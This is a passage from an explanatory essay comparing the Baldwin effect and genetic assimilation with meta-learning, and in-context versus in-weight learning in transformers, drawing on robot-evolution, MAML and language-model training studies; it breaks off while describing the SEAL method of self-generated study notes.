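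The result is surprising because fitness depended only on performance at the end of learning. Mayley's argument about learning costs implies that selection should then not depend on how quickly a body learns. Gupta and colleagues explain that stable, energy-efficient bodies both perform better in the end and are easier to control from the start. Selection for final performance therefore also favors faster learning.

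Another possible reason comes from *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026), which reports that stopping learning too early underestimates what a body could eventually do, and so favours bodies that improve quickly at first over those that would be better in the long run. If some bodies in the 2021 experiment were still improving when training ended, their final reward partly measured how fast they learned. Gupta and colleagues found that learning had largely levelled off by then, which limits this explanation but does not rule it out.

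The experiment evolved bodies that make learning easier, much like the general talents Downing thought could become innate. It does not support the innateness claim, because a tenth-generation newborn still has to learn to move. It also does not test the speed claim, because it had no population without learning for comparison.

#### When robots inherit what their parents learned

Other researchers have let robots inherit learned controllers as well as bodies, which is Lamarckian inheritance. They call the version without inherited learning "Darwinian", but it corresponds to the Baldwinian version here because its robots still learn. Eiben and colleagues (2023), in *Lamarck's Revenge*, found that newborn robots did better with Lamarckian inheritance because their inherited controllers suited their bodies more closely. Lamarckian inheritance also strengthened the tendency to evolve bodies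 that learn well.

Luo, Miras and colleagues (2024), in *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments*, found that the Lamarckian robots still did better in a changing environment, where a parent's lessons go out of date. *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) confirms this for rough ground that changes to varying degrees, but reports that inheriting the parent's controller was a handicap when the robots had to travel in the opposite direction in each new generation. A simple direction sensor largely removed the handicap, since one controller could then learn to handle both directions. The benefit of inheritance therefore depends on whether what the parent learned conflicts with the new task and whether the robot can detect which task it faces.

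### Evolving a good place to start learning

If tasks conflict and the learner cannot tell them apart in advance, no fixed behaviour will suit them all, but some starting points are better to learn from than others. Finding a good starting point is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. The system learns a single task quickly in an inner loop, while a slower outer loop changes the starting point for every task.

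Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a widely used method, known as MAML. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Let θ be the starting weights and L_i(θ) the network's error on task i. In the inner loop, the network takes a step of gradient descent, which changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

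θ_i′ = θ − α∇L_i(θ),

where ∇L_i(θ) is the gradient of the error and α sets the size of the step. The outer loop then adjusts θ to reduce the total error after this step,

Σ L_i(θ_i′),

and discards the learned weights θ_i′.

An invented example with a single weight shows what difference this makes. The error on task A is θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, and the error on task B is 2(θ − 10)², which is lowest at θ = 10. With α = 0.2 for both tasks, learning is faster on task B because its error curve is steeper.

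| Starting weight | Total error before learning | Total error after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 20.8 |
| 2 | 130 | 6.4 |

Ordinary training on both tasks together would set the starting weight to 8, which gives the lowest error before learning. MAML would set it to 2, which gives a much higher error at first but the lowest after one step. MAML's starting weight is close to the answer for task A because the network learns that task slowly. This fits the pattern in the simulations by Morgan and colleagues.

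Finn and colleagues tested MAML on sine waves of varying height and position. After training on many waves, a network could fit a new one from as few as five points. Even when all the points came from one half of the range, it could infer the shape of the other half. A network with ordinary training on the same waves could not. On a harder test, networks sorted pictures into five unfamiliar categories after seeing one example of each. MAML was right 49% of the time, compared with 29% for ordinary training followed by fine-tuning.

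#### Replacing the outer gradient with evolution

Like a Baldwinian algorithm, MAML scores a starting point by how well the network does after learning, then discards the learned weights. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) made the connection explicit by keeping gradient descent in the inner loop and using evolution in the outer one. Each individual inherited starting weights and, in some experiments, learning settings such as the step size.

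On the sine-wave task, evolution matched MAML's accuracy. The evolved network produced a sine wave before it had seen any points, and five learning steps then adjusted the wave to the right height and position. The general shape had become innate while the details were still learned, as Turney's idea of shifting bias would predict.

The methods differ mainly in how they find a better starting point. MAML calculates which way to move the starting weights by following the effect of a small change through the learning step, which requires the gradient of a gradient. Evolution tries random variations and keeps the ones that work. In simple cases MAML therefore needs less data. But the learning process must be differentiable, and the calculation becomes impractical with many learning steps. Evolution needs only the final score, so it can handle any number of steps and change features that have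 no gradient, such as a fixed menu of movements. Finn and colleagues found that MAML's computation can be partly reduced by leaving out the second gradient, which hardly affected accuracy on the picture test.

Fernando and colleagues then compared the three kinds of evolution on a simulated running cheetah. Each animal lived through ten episodes. In one task, the target speed rose slightly with each episode. Lamarckian evolution did best, followed by Baldwinian and then Darwinian. In the other task, the animal had to run forwards and backwards in alternate episodes. Baldwinian evolution did best, and Lamarckian evolution did worst because its animals only ran backwards.

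They conclude that Baldwinian evolution is better when tasks are varied or change quickly, and Lamarckian evolution is better when tasks are similar. The robot studies agree, but the cheetah experiment is weak evidence. The direction task had only five runs, just one of them Darwinian. The Baldwinian animals also returned to their inherited weights before every episode, whereas the Lamarckian animals kept their learning from one episode to the next. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of inheriting what a parent learned with the effect of keeping what was learned during life. The speed task also favored animals that kept their learning, since what they learned for one target was a good starting point for the next.

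Learning persisted in the Baldwinian runs on the direction task. The learning step size evolved to high values, while in the Lamarckian runs it fell to the lowest value that evolution reached. Baldwinian animals had to relearn the right direction in every episode, so faster learning was always useful. No set of fixed weights could do well in both directions, so the task's design made complete genetic assimilation impossible.

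The amount an individual learns also affects the outcome in these algorithms. Fernando and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which Ron Keesing and David Stork evolved starting weights for a network that recognised handwritten digits. Both too much learning and too little slowed evolution, for much the same reasons as in Hinton and Nowlan's model. The weights evolved considerably faster when individuals received varying amounts of learning, because the performance of those with little time to learn still showed which starting weights were better.

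### When is it a Baldwin effect?

Many algorithms now combine evolution with learning, but not everything they produce is a Baldwin effect. Resendez Prado (2026), in *Personality Requires Struggle*, applied the idea to chess. Each agent had a ready-made model that predicted moves and eight small evolved networks that altered the model's preferences. The networks adjusted their own connections during a game, but offspring did not inherit the adjustments. Populations of 20 evolved for 50 generations, in ten runs with learning and ten without. Winning counted for only 20% of fitness, and matching predicted moves for 60%.

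Resendez Prado describes three regimes:

- In the "exploration" regime, agents could learn and played against a different chess model. The runs developed different styles of play, and several were still improving at the end.
- In the "lottery" regime, the opponent was the same but agents could not learn. Progress came in lucky jumps and then usually stopped. Eight of the ten runs ended with a win rate of exactly 50%, compared with one of the ten runs with learning.
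- In the "transparent" regime, agents could learn, but their opponent used the same model as they did. The evolved networks stopped contributing anything, and in three of the four set-ups the agents simply came to play the model's own moves.

The transparent regime depends on the opponent, not on whether agents can learn, so it provides no evidence about the Baldwin effect. The contrast between exploration and lottery is more relevant, but average fitness was 0.47 with learning and 0.49 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Learning may have made the runs more varied. The difference in variation was just significant in one statistical test but not in another, which had little power with so few runs.

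Resendez Prado also switched learning off in one evolved agent, and it still matched 44% of the predicted moves, compared with 22.5% for the unaltered model. He interprets this as partial genetic assimilation. But the populations that never learned averaged 42%, so ordinary selection could have produced the same result. In a second agent, switching learning off improved the win rate against all three opponents. He does not claim to have fully demonstrated a Baldwin effect, and says that doing so would require tracking assimilation over hundreds of generations.

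Ge and Cheng (2026) are more cautious about their results in *Neuroevolution Arena*. They simulated a grid of up to 10,000 cells that compete for space and energy, each with its own neural network. In one version, the first layer evolved and the later layers learned by reinforcement during the cell's life. In the others, the layers either all evolved or all learned.

Ge and Cheng deny that the mixed version demonstrates the Baldwin effect, though it may look like it because evolution supplies an inherited foundation for learning. They had decided in advance which layers would evolve and which would learn, so evolution did not produce that division. When two cells reproduced, the offspring also inherited the average of their learned weights in some of the later layers, which is closer to Lamarckian inheritance. Learning was switched off during the final contests, so they could not measure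 any benefit from adapting to an opponent.

The mixed version did not come out ahead in the contests either. With the smaller of two network designs, its training fitness was more than twice that of evolution alone, but it lost two of their three matched comparisons. With the larger design, the version in which every layer learned beat both of the others. Each version had only three training runs, and in most pairings the same version did not win all three.

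Ge and Cheng say that a real test would have to vary which layers learn and when, or let that schedule evolve, and then measure how well the cells adapt by learning. To test the innateness claim, researchers would also have to stop offspring from inheriting learned weights and compare newborns before any learning with newborns from a population that had evolved without learning.

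## Training and in-context learning compared with evolution and plasticity

A language model also adapts in two loops. It is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. Developers then usually fix the weights and release the model, but it can still adapt to the prompt a user types. If a prompt defines three invented words, for example, the model can use them correctly in its reply. Its weights stay the same, so the next conversation starts without those words.

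Researchers call this temporary adaptation in-context learning, as opposed to in-weight learning, which stores information in the weights during training. In the networks that Fernando and colleagues evolved, the inner loop changed the weights by gradient descent. In a language model, it changes only the temporary activity that the prompt sets off in the network. Researchers first observed in-context learning in GPT-3, whose training was not designed specifically to promote it (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023, *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*).

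### The comparison item by item

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, compare in-weight learning to genetic evolution and in-context learning to phenotypic plasticity. The full comparison runs as follows:

| In a species | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights |
| Generations of evolution | Steps of training |
| Environmental cue | Prompt |
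| Phenotype | Output |
| Phenotypic plasticity | In-context learning |
| Evolution of a fixed trait | In-weight learning |
| Genetic assimilation | A shift from using the prompt to using the weights |

Their example of plasticity is the water flea *Daphnia*. A flea that detects chemicals from a predator grows a protective helmet and a tail spine, while a genetically identical flea that detects none grows neither. Similarly, one set of weights produces different outputs for different prompts. Their example of assimilation is Waddington's flies, which came to lose a wing vein even without the heat shock. A model would do something similar if it first copied an answer from its prompt and later gave the same answer whatever the prompt contained.

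Training and in-context learning are not fully separate, because training has to build the ability to use a prompt, just as evolution has to produce plasticity. The useful distinction is between weights that store an answer and weights that store a way of finding the answer in the prompt.

Ku and colleagues claim only that the two systems face the same kind of problem and solve it in functionally similar ways, not that training works like genetics or that a prompt works like embryonic development. Even at this level, a prompt is an unusual cue because it may contain the answer itself. The smell of a predator can trigger a water flea to grow a helmet, but the smell contains no example of a helmet. A model that copies an answer from its prompt is therefore more like a gull copying another gull than a water flea growing a helmet.

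### Two tasks that allow either strategy

Biologists expect fixed traits to evolve where the environment is stable, and plasticity where it changes but offers reliable cues. Ku and colleagues tested whether the same conditions affect how much a small transformer relies on what it learned in training and how much on in-context learning. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of its input.

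The first task uses sine waves, as Finn and colleagues did. At each training step there is one current curve, y = A sin(x + φ). The prompt gives ten points and asks for the curve's height at another value of x. Random noise with variance σ² shifts the points up or down, so a low σ² makes the prompt a reliable cue. The height and position of the curve, written together as θ, change from step to step by the rule

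θ_t = αθ_{t−1} + (1 − α)θ̃_t,

where θ̃_t is a new random draw. If α is 0, every step brings an unrelated curve. If α is 1, the curve never changes.

The second task uses Omniglot, a collection of images of 1,623 different handwritten characters. Each character has a hidden label, 0 or 1. The prompt shows two labelled images and a third that the model must label, which always shows the same character as one of the first two. The model can copy the matching image's label from the prompt or recall the character's label from its weights. The cue's reliability, ρ, is the probability that the labels in the prompt are correct. At each training step, every character keeps its hidden label with probability γ and otherwise switches. Ku and colleagues measure stability here as α = 2γ − 1, which puts both tasks on the same scale.

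The model had four layers and trained for 50,000 steps, with 128 prompts in each. Ku and colleagues tried 273 combinations of settings and ran each three times. They then tested the model on prompts that contradicted its current training environment. For instance, the ten points might come from one sine wave while the current training curve was another. They measured how far the model's answer was from the one the prompt implied (E_ICL) and from the one the training environment implied (E_IWL), and combined the two errors into a score:

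S = E_IWL / (E_ICL + E_IWL).

A score near 1 means the model follows the prompt, and a score near 0 means it follows its weights. If its error is 0.1 when measured against the prompt and 0.9 when measured against the training environment, the score is 0.9.

### What stability and reliable cues do

In both tasks, the models relied less on the prompt as the environment became more stable. (One subheading in the paper has this backwards, but the text beneath it and the abstract make clear that this is a slip.) When the environment changed quickly and the prompts were reliable, the models relied heavily on the prompt. Both results match what biologists expect of plasticity.

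In Omniglot, stability made little difference until it was very high. Below an α of about 0.95, the model's strategy depended mostly on how reliable the labels were. A likely reason is that memorising a label is worthwhile only if the label lasts long enough for the weights to learn it. If all characters are equally common, each is the subject of a question about once every 13 steps. At an α of 0.95, a label lasts 40 steps on average, so the model is tested on it about three times before it changes. At 0.999, it lasts 2,000 steps, which allows about 160 tests.

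The sine-wave results are harder to interpret because the rule for θ also affects how much the curves vary. In the long run, their spread at α = 0.8 is a third of what it is at α = 0. Higher values of α below 1 therefore make the curves vary less as well as change more slowly, and one average curve stored in the weights fits them all fairly well. The test prompts, however, come from the full range, so some of the model's apparent reliance on its weights may reflect unfamiliar prompts rather than stability.

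In the Omniglot experiments, when the labels in the prompt were always correct, the model kept using them even if no label ever changed. Biologists would instead expect selection to remove plasticity in such an environment, because they assume that plasticity takes resources to maintain. Ku and colleagues suggest that using the prompt may take a transformer almost no resources, or that memorising 1,623 labels may take too many to be worthwhile.

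The result departs less from the biological theory if that theory includes Mayley's condition that learning must have drawbacks. When labels are always correct, a model that copies them makes no mistakes and gains nothing by memorising them as well. If labels are correct only 95% of the time, copying fails in one prompt in 20, so memorising has an advantage.

### The cheaper strategy comes first

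The model sometimes changed strategy during training. In Omniglot with labels that never changed, it relied on the prompt early in training and gradually came to rely more on its weights, as in genetic assimilation. In the sine-wave task at α = 0.8, by contrast, it relied on its weights at first and began to use the prompt well only later, particularly when the points contained little noise.

Ku and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each strategy is to learn. The model adopts the easier one first, even if the other is better in the long run. In Omniglot, a model must memorise 1,623 labels to answer from its weights, but to answer from the prompt it only needs to match two images and copy a label. With sine waves, the weights need to store just one rough curve, while using the prompt requires the network to learn a complicated procedure for working out a curve from ten points.

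They measured this cost with the prequential codelength,

L = −Σ log P(y_t | x_t; θ_{t−1}),

where θ now stands for the model's weights. The formula adds up the model's errors over the whole of training, scoring each example before the model learns from it. A strategy that takes a long time to learn builds up a large total. For each strategy, they used an environment in which the other was of little use. To measure the cost of memorising Omniglot labels, for example, they fixed the hidden labels and made those in the prompt random. Using the prompt turned out to be cheaper in Omniglot, and using the weights was cheaper with sine waves.

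This measurement alone is not strong evidence, because a strategy that is quick to learn by itself is very likely to appear first. A second experiment is more convincing because it directly changed how long the characters take to learn. Ku and colleagues reduced the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, with α at 0.999 and prompt labels that were correct 95% of the time. Seeing every character at least once takes about 13,000 random draws with 1,623 characters, but only about 520 with 100. The model relied on the prompt throughout when trained on the full set, but with 100 characters it first relied on its weights, scoring below 0.2, and later switched to the prompt.

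The cost explains the start of that run better than its end. With only 100 characters, the model should have had plenty of chances to learn each new label in its weights. One possible reason for the switch is that the training schedule kept shrinking the weight updates, which may have left them too small to keep up with the changing labels.

A network may also start out close to one of the available strategies. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) analyses a network that, before any training, spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. This is almost the same as predicting the next item from how often each item has appeared so far, so the network needs to learn little more to use that strategy.

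### In-context learning that appears and then fades

Two years earlier, Singh and colleagues had found that in-context learning can disappear if training continues long enough. In each training prompt, the model saw eight labelled Omniglot images and had to predict the label of a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and each character's label stayed the same throughout training, so the model could succeed either by using the labels in the prompt or by memorising them. To test for in-context learning, they randomly relabelled the characters as 0 or 1 in each prompt, which made the memorised labels useless.

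The models' accuracy on this test rose and then slowly fell, while their performance on the training task kept improving. Earlier researchers had missed the decline because they stopped training after 500,000 steps, before accuracy had peaked. Singh and colleagues trained most of their models for 50 million steps.

This casts doubt on the exception that Ku and colleagues found. Singh and colleagues also used fixed labels and perfectly reliable prompts, but their models moved to in-weight learning. Ku and colleagues' models saw 6.4 million prompts and might have made the same change with more training, though the two experiments also differ in other ways, including the number of possible labels.

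Singh and colleagues also varied the model and the data:

- Deeper models did not keep in-context learning for longer, but wider ones lost it more slowly.
- With more kinds of character, each appeared less often and the decline was slower.
- Making some characters moderately more common than others delayed the decline, but when a few characters dominated the data, in-context learning never appeared.
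- A penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularisation, stopped the decline for as long as they trained the models, unless the penalty was too strong.

They suggested that the two strategies compete for limited space inside the network. A wider network has more space, which would explain why it lost in-context learning more slowly.

#### What replaces it

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the decline of in-context learning in a two-layer network and found that the prompt still matters afterwards. Suppose the network has learned in training that character X has label 24. At the end of training, it gives 24 for X if that label is anywhere in the prompt, even beside the wrong character. If 24 is absent, it does little better than chance. Its weights store which label belongs to X, but it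 can produce the label only by copying it from the prompt. Because the network still needs the label in the prompt, the change is partial assimilation at most.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues also found a reason why the model eventually relies on its weights instead of the prompt. The matching image in the prompt is usually a different drawing of the same character, so a model that relies on it has to match two drawings that vary, while the label stored in the weights stays the same. When the researchers made the two images identical, in-context learning persisted, both in the two-layer network and in a 12-layer one like those of 2023. Mayley's condition therefore seems to hold here as well, since the model stops relying on the prompt if doing so has even a small drawback and continues if it has none.

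#### Why the order is so regular

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the decline as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In one of the paper's tasks, a transformer is given balls drawn from an urn and must predict the next one. Training uses a fixed number of urns, D, each with its own mixture of balls. A generalising strategy estimates the mixture from the balls in the prompt, and works for any urn. A memorising strategy stores all D mixtures and uses the prompt only to identify which urn the balls came from. The memorising strategy is more accurate on the training urns, but it is more complicated and fails on new urns.

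They model the balance between the strategies as

η = γN^(1−a)·ΔL − ΔK,

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much more accurate memorising is on the training urns, and ΔK measures how much more complicated it is. The constants γ and a depend on the task and the network. While η is negative, the model mostly generalises, and once η is positive, it mostly memorises. Early in training N is small, so the simpler strategy wins. As N grows, the accuracy term grows with it and eventually overtakes the complexity term. Setting η to zero gives the time of the change:

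N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−a)).

If a were 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL would quadruple this time. More urns make memorising more complicated and reduce its advantage in accuracy, so the time before the change grows faster than the number of urns. With enough urns, the two strategies make nearly the same predictions, ΔL approaches zero, and the model may never stop generalising. With three fitted constants for each task, this approach predicted the outputs of small transformers very closely throughout training.

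In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached a compatible conclusion by comparing the errors of memorising answers and learning from the prompt. The error of a memorised answer falls as the model sees more examples of the same question, whereas irrelevant examples in the prompt keep the error of in-context learning from falling below a certain level. In their experiments, models therefore stopped using the prompt for common classes sooner than for rare ones, and for a while used both strategies. In-context learning never faded when the inputs were noisy enough to make memorising difficult.

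The sine-wave models of Ku and colleagues relied on their weights first, which is consistent with this. In that task, the weights stored a rough average curve, which is simpler than a procedure for fitting any curve.

### Do large language models lose it?

The 2023 experiments used small models and artificial data, and Singh and colleagues noted that nobody had documented the decline in a large language model. They thought the mix of many rare words and a few very common ones in ordinary text might delay the decline.

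Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that in-context learning did not generally decline during training in seven Pythia models, which are openly released language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They gave the models ten examples of a task in each prompt and measured accuracy at eight points in training. Accuracy began to rise early and kept rising gradually until training ended.

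One of the mechanisms behind it, induction heads, did level off or weaken slightly. These parts of the network find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Function-vector heads, which represent the task as a whole, appeared after about 16,000 steps and grew stronger until the end of training. Many of these had started as induction heads. In these models, a more capable form of in-context learning took over from a simpler one. This is more like an animal learning in a better way than like a learned habit becoming an instinct.

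Chan and colleagues tested what happens when a prompt contradicts what a model has memorised, which Yin and Steinhardt did not do. They used Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters. They trained it further to memorise where eight people lived, then stated in the prompt that these people lived elsewhere. When the prompt named an imaginary city, the original model always repeated it, but the retrained model sometimes gave the memorised city instead. This shows that extra training on a fact can make a real language model ignore its prompt about that fact, but not that ordinary training has this effect.

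*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, using saved versions of two families of openly released models, OLMo3 and Apertus, from many points in training. In one test, the prompt labelled favourable reviews as negative and unfavourable ones as positive. A model that follows the prompt will call the next favourable review negative, while one that relies on what it learned in training will call it positive. The models switched suddenly between these two strategies, and were still doing so after trillions of tokens of training.

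The way the models used the prompt also changed suddenly. In another test, the answers to a series of sums were 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the answer to the last sum broke the pattern. OLMo3's 32-billion-parameter model got the last sum right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, never after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% of the time after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests stayed steady throughout training.

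These reversals do not fit the comparison with genetic assimilation, because Waddington's flies did not alternate between needing heat and not needing it. Wen and colleagues also used only versions of the models from a stage of training in which the data came in random order, so the environment was equally stable throughout, yet the models' behaviour kept changing.

Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow strategies compete for limited space in the network, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which one prevails. In a preliminary experiment, they continued training the 32-billion-parameter model on data chosen to favour one strategy or the other. Its behaviour on the sums test then settled towards the favoured strategy, whereas a model trained on random data kept switching. The result supports Ku and colleagues' view that the training environment determines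 the strategy, though over much shorter periods than in their experiments.

The larger language models followed the prompt more often, and on one set of film reviews the smaller ones consistently stuck to their memorised labels. But in the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found that widening part of the network led to more memorising. The difference may arise because a bigger network can memorise an urn task completely, but not trillions of tokens of text.

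### Does using the prompt help the weights learn?

Even a perfect parallel with assimilation would not establish a Baldwin effect, since the weights might have stored the same answer without in-context learning. Watkins raised the same objection about learned traits in animals. To answer it, researchers would have to show that early in-context learning makes a model acquire an in-weight solution sooner, or a different one. Ku and colleagues leave this test to future research.

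The best evidence on how the two strategies affect each other comes from the two-layer network of Singh and colleagues, in which the in-weight strategy helped in-context learning rather than the reverse. When they trained the network on data that only in-context learning could solve, it learned very slowly until they gave it the second layer of a fully trained network that relied mainly on stored labels. Both strategies use almost the same second layer, and the change from one to the other happens in the first, so the slow development of the in-weight strategy helps in-context learning to appear. But once the in-weight strategy had fully formed, in-context learning no longer emerged.

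There is also a small sign that in-context learning slows learning in the weights. As in-context learning formed, the network briefly got worse at using its stored labels before improving again. Singh and colleagues think competition between the two strategies may be responsible. The hiding effect could add to the delay, because a model that can already copy the right answer from its prompt makes fewer errors, so training changes its weights less.

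## Where AI training works differently from evolution

Natural selection and AI training both respond to how well a system performs after it has adapted, so the hiding effect can arise in either. But selection makes the genes of successful individuals more common, whatever each gene contributed, while training calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly.

### Finding which way to change

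Hinton and Nowlan pointed out that Lamarckian inheritance would require working backwards from learned behaviour to the genes that could produce it. AI training avoids the equivalent problem of working backwards from the right behaviour to the weights that would produce it. For each weight, the standard method, backpropagation, calculates only whether the error would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger, and how steeply. The training algorithm then changes all the weights a little and repeats the calculation.

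Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight w and then by a weight v. The input is 2, w is 0.5 and v is 3, so the output is 3. The right output is 6, and the error is half the square of the difference, or 4.5. Working back from the output, the algorithm calculates that a small increase in v raises the output by the same amount, while a small increase in w raises it by six times the increase. The gradient is therefore −3 for v and −18 for w. Subtracting 0.01 times the gradient from each weight raises v to 3.03 and w to 0.68, which reduces the error to 1.77.

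An evolutionary algorithm would have to test randomly altered copies of the network. About half of all tiny random changes reduce the error, but in a network with n weights, a random change typically has only about 1/√n of the effect of an equally large step along the gradient, or a millionth for a network with a trillion weights. A population can make up some of the difference by testing many changes at once.

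Backpropagation can also work through an inner learning process, as MAML showed. In the transformer experiments by Ku and colleagues, the error depended on the model's answer to the final question, after it had used the prompt. If the model copied the wrong label, backpropagation could trace the mistake through the attention that had picked the wrong image. The same update could also strengthen weights that would give the right answer without the prompt. Selection cannot trace a failure to particular genes within one individual. A bird that dies because it never learned to open a pod passes on none of its genes, including those that helped.

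This difference weakens the argument that learning in the inner loop should speed up the outer one. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning helped because it gave evolution a slope to follow where there had been none, but gradient training usually has one already.

But backpropagation works only when there is a slope to follow. Reinforcement learning on language models often rewards only complete success, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that developers therefore first train the model on similar material until some of its attempts succeed. Evolution in the 1987 simulation likewise made progress only after an organism had come close enough to the right wiring to learn it.

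The hiding effect is also unaffected. A language model's error on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that word. Suppose a change in the weights would raise the probability of the right answer from 20% to 40% without a prompt, but only from 95% to 96% with a helpful one. The change would reduce the error by 0.69 without the prompt and by only 0.01 with it. The gain function applies here too, with the probability of the right answer in place of fitness. The prompt multiplies the 20% by 4.75 and the 40% by only 2.4, so it weakens the training pressure toward the change.

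### How much information passes through

Selection gains two bits of information when it determines which of the four DNA letters occupies a position in the genome. The online essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* repeats an old argument that sets a strict limit on how fast this can happen. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive, selection has kept one in eight, which amounts to three bits per generation. In an addendum, the essay reports that a simulation with sexual reproduction did not match this result.

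Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a much looser limit. The information gained in a generation is at most

kNC, where C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g.

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how unequally individuals reproduce. In its formula, x_g is the share of the population with genotype g, and w_g is that genotype's fitness relative to the average. If half the population is 10% fitter than average and the other half is 10% less fit, C is about 0.007. A sexual population of 10,000 could then gain up to about 145 bits per generation.

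Selection comes close to this limit only when it acts weakly on each gene. Hledík and colleagues calculate that with a C of 0.03, the same population could gain 600 bits per generation, enough to fill a tenth of the human genome's capacity in a million generations. They think this probably didn't happen, partly because changing conditions can undo earlier adaptation.

Training on text can take in far more information than selection can. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 has about a trillion weights, or 3 × 10^13 bits, and learned from about 10^13 tokens, which gives it room for about three bits per token. If a model stored three bits from every token, one training step on a million tokens would add three million bits, 5,000 times the 600 bits in the biology example. This ratio is only a rough guide,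 because it compares storage space with how far selection has shifted a population, and because a training step is not equivalent to a generation.

Reinforcement learning takes in much less information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates about one bit per attempt, even when an attempt contains thousands of tokens. On that estimate, 320,000 attempts at maths problems supplied at most 320,000 bits. In the experiments, adjusting three million added parameters worked as well as adjusting the whole eight-billion-parameter model, which fits the estimate. Selection gains 0.06 bits per individual in the example of 600 bits for 10,000 individuals, so by this measure reinforcement learning is closer to selection than to training on text.

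Reinforcement learning also assigns credit crudely. When an attempt succeeds, a basic algorithm makes every step in it more likely, including the useless ones, much as question marks spread by hitch-hiking in Harvey's simulations. Averaging over many attempts reduces the problem.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, which describes its own argument as speculative, points out that reinforcement learning can transform a model's performance on a task within a few hundred steps, even though it supplies few bits of information. Most of what a model learns by predicting text is irrelevant to any particular task, whereas the single bit from a reward is about the task itself. Natural selection has the same advantage, because its few bits all concern survival and reproduction. But a reward's few bits could not teach a model language from scratch.

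Selection uses the information it does get efficiently. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura showed that a lineage loses growth as it gains information. Suppose one asexual bacterium in 1,024 carries a useful variant, which then takes over. The population ends up about a thousandth of the size it would have reached if every bacterium had carried the variant from the start, so it has lost ten doublings in gaining ten bits of information.

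McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, found that Kimura's model did not fit their experiments with the bacterium *E. coli*. They replaced his measure of lost growth with "regret", a term from machine learning theory. Here, regret compares the growth of an evolving lineage with that of one whose mix of types stays fixed through the same environmental changes. They prove that the information gained through selection cannot exceed this regret, and their experiments support this. They also prove that, in the long run, selection is an optimal method for solving the basic problem facing evolving populations.

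Selection is slow mainly because differences in reproduction provide so little information, not because it uses that information badly. The number of generations a trait needs to become innate therefore cannot be converted into a number of training steps. Findings about which parts of a trait become innate first are more likely to apply to AI training, because the order depends on how much each part reduces error rather than on the speed of the outer loop.

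### The genomic bottleneck

A genome can also store far less information than a brain. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates that the human genome can hold about one gigabyte. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections, and specifying the target neuron of each takes about 37 bits. A complete wiring diagram would therefore take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times more than the genome can hold. A worm with 302 neurons could inherit such a diagram, but a mammal has to inherit rules for growing its brain. Zador calls this restriction the genomic bottleneck.

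A large language model has no such bottleneck. By the estimate above, GPT-4's weights take up about 5,000 times as much space as the human genome, though this is less than a hundredth of Zador's figure for the brain. A developer building a new version from an old one can copy every weight, including those that store particular facts.

This weakens the expectation that the abilities that become innate will be mostly general ones. Downing's chess player could not pass on memorised openings through a few mutations, but a model can store thousands of openings in its weights and pass them all on. Competition for space still matters, since even a large model cannot memorise everything.

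Zador suggests that the bottleneck may be useful because it favours simple wiring rules that work for many purposes. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex, for instance, have quite similar wiring. He also notes that the human genome could have been larger, since some animals have far larger genomes, such as the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours.

Researchers can test the idea by making a small network generate the weights of a bigger one. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* reports that this steers the bigger network towards simple, reusable circuits. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), networks with generated weights did as well on two tasks as directly trained networks, and the generated weights were much easier to compress. These results support Zador's suggestion, but they come from networks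 far simpler than a brain.

### Writing what a model learned back into its weights

Developers can write what a model learned from a prompt into its weights, which is Lamarckian inheritance in form. One method, prompt distillation, is to collect the model's answers to many questions with the prompt in place, then train it to give the same answers without the prompt. Developers do not need to know in advance which weights to change, because backpropagation calculates how to adjust them to match the collected answers.

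Other methods keep only part of what the model learned. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write its own study notes, which they call self-edits. Their method, known as SEAL, works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of notes about what it implies.
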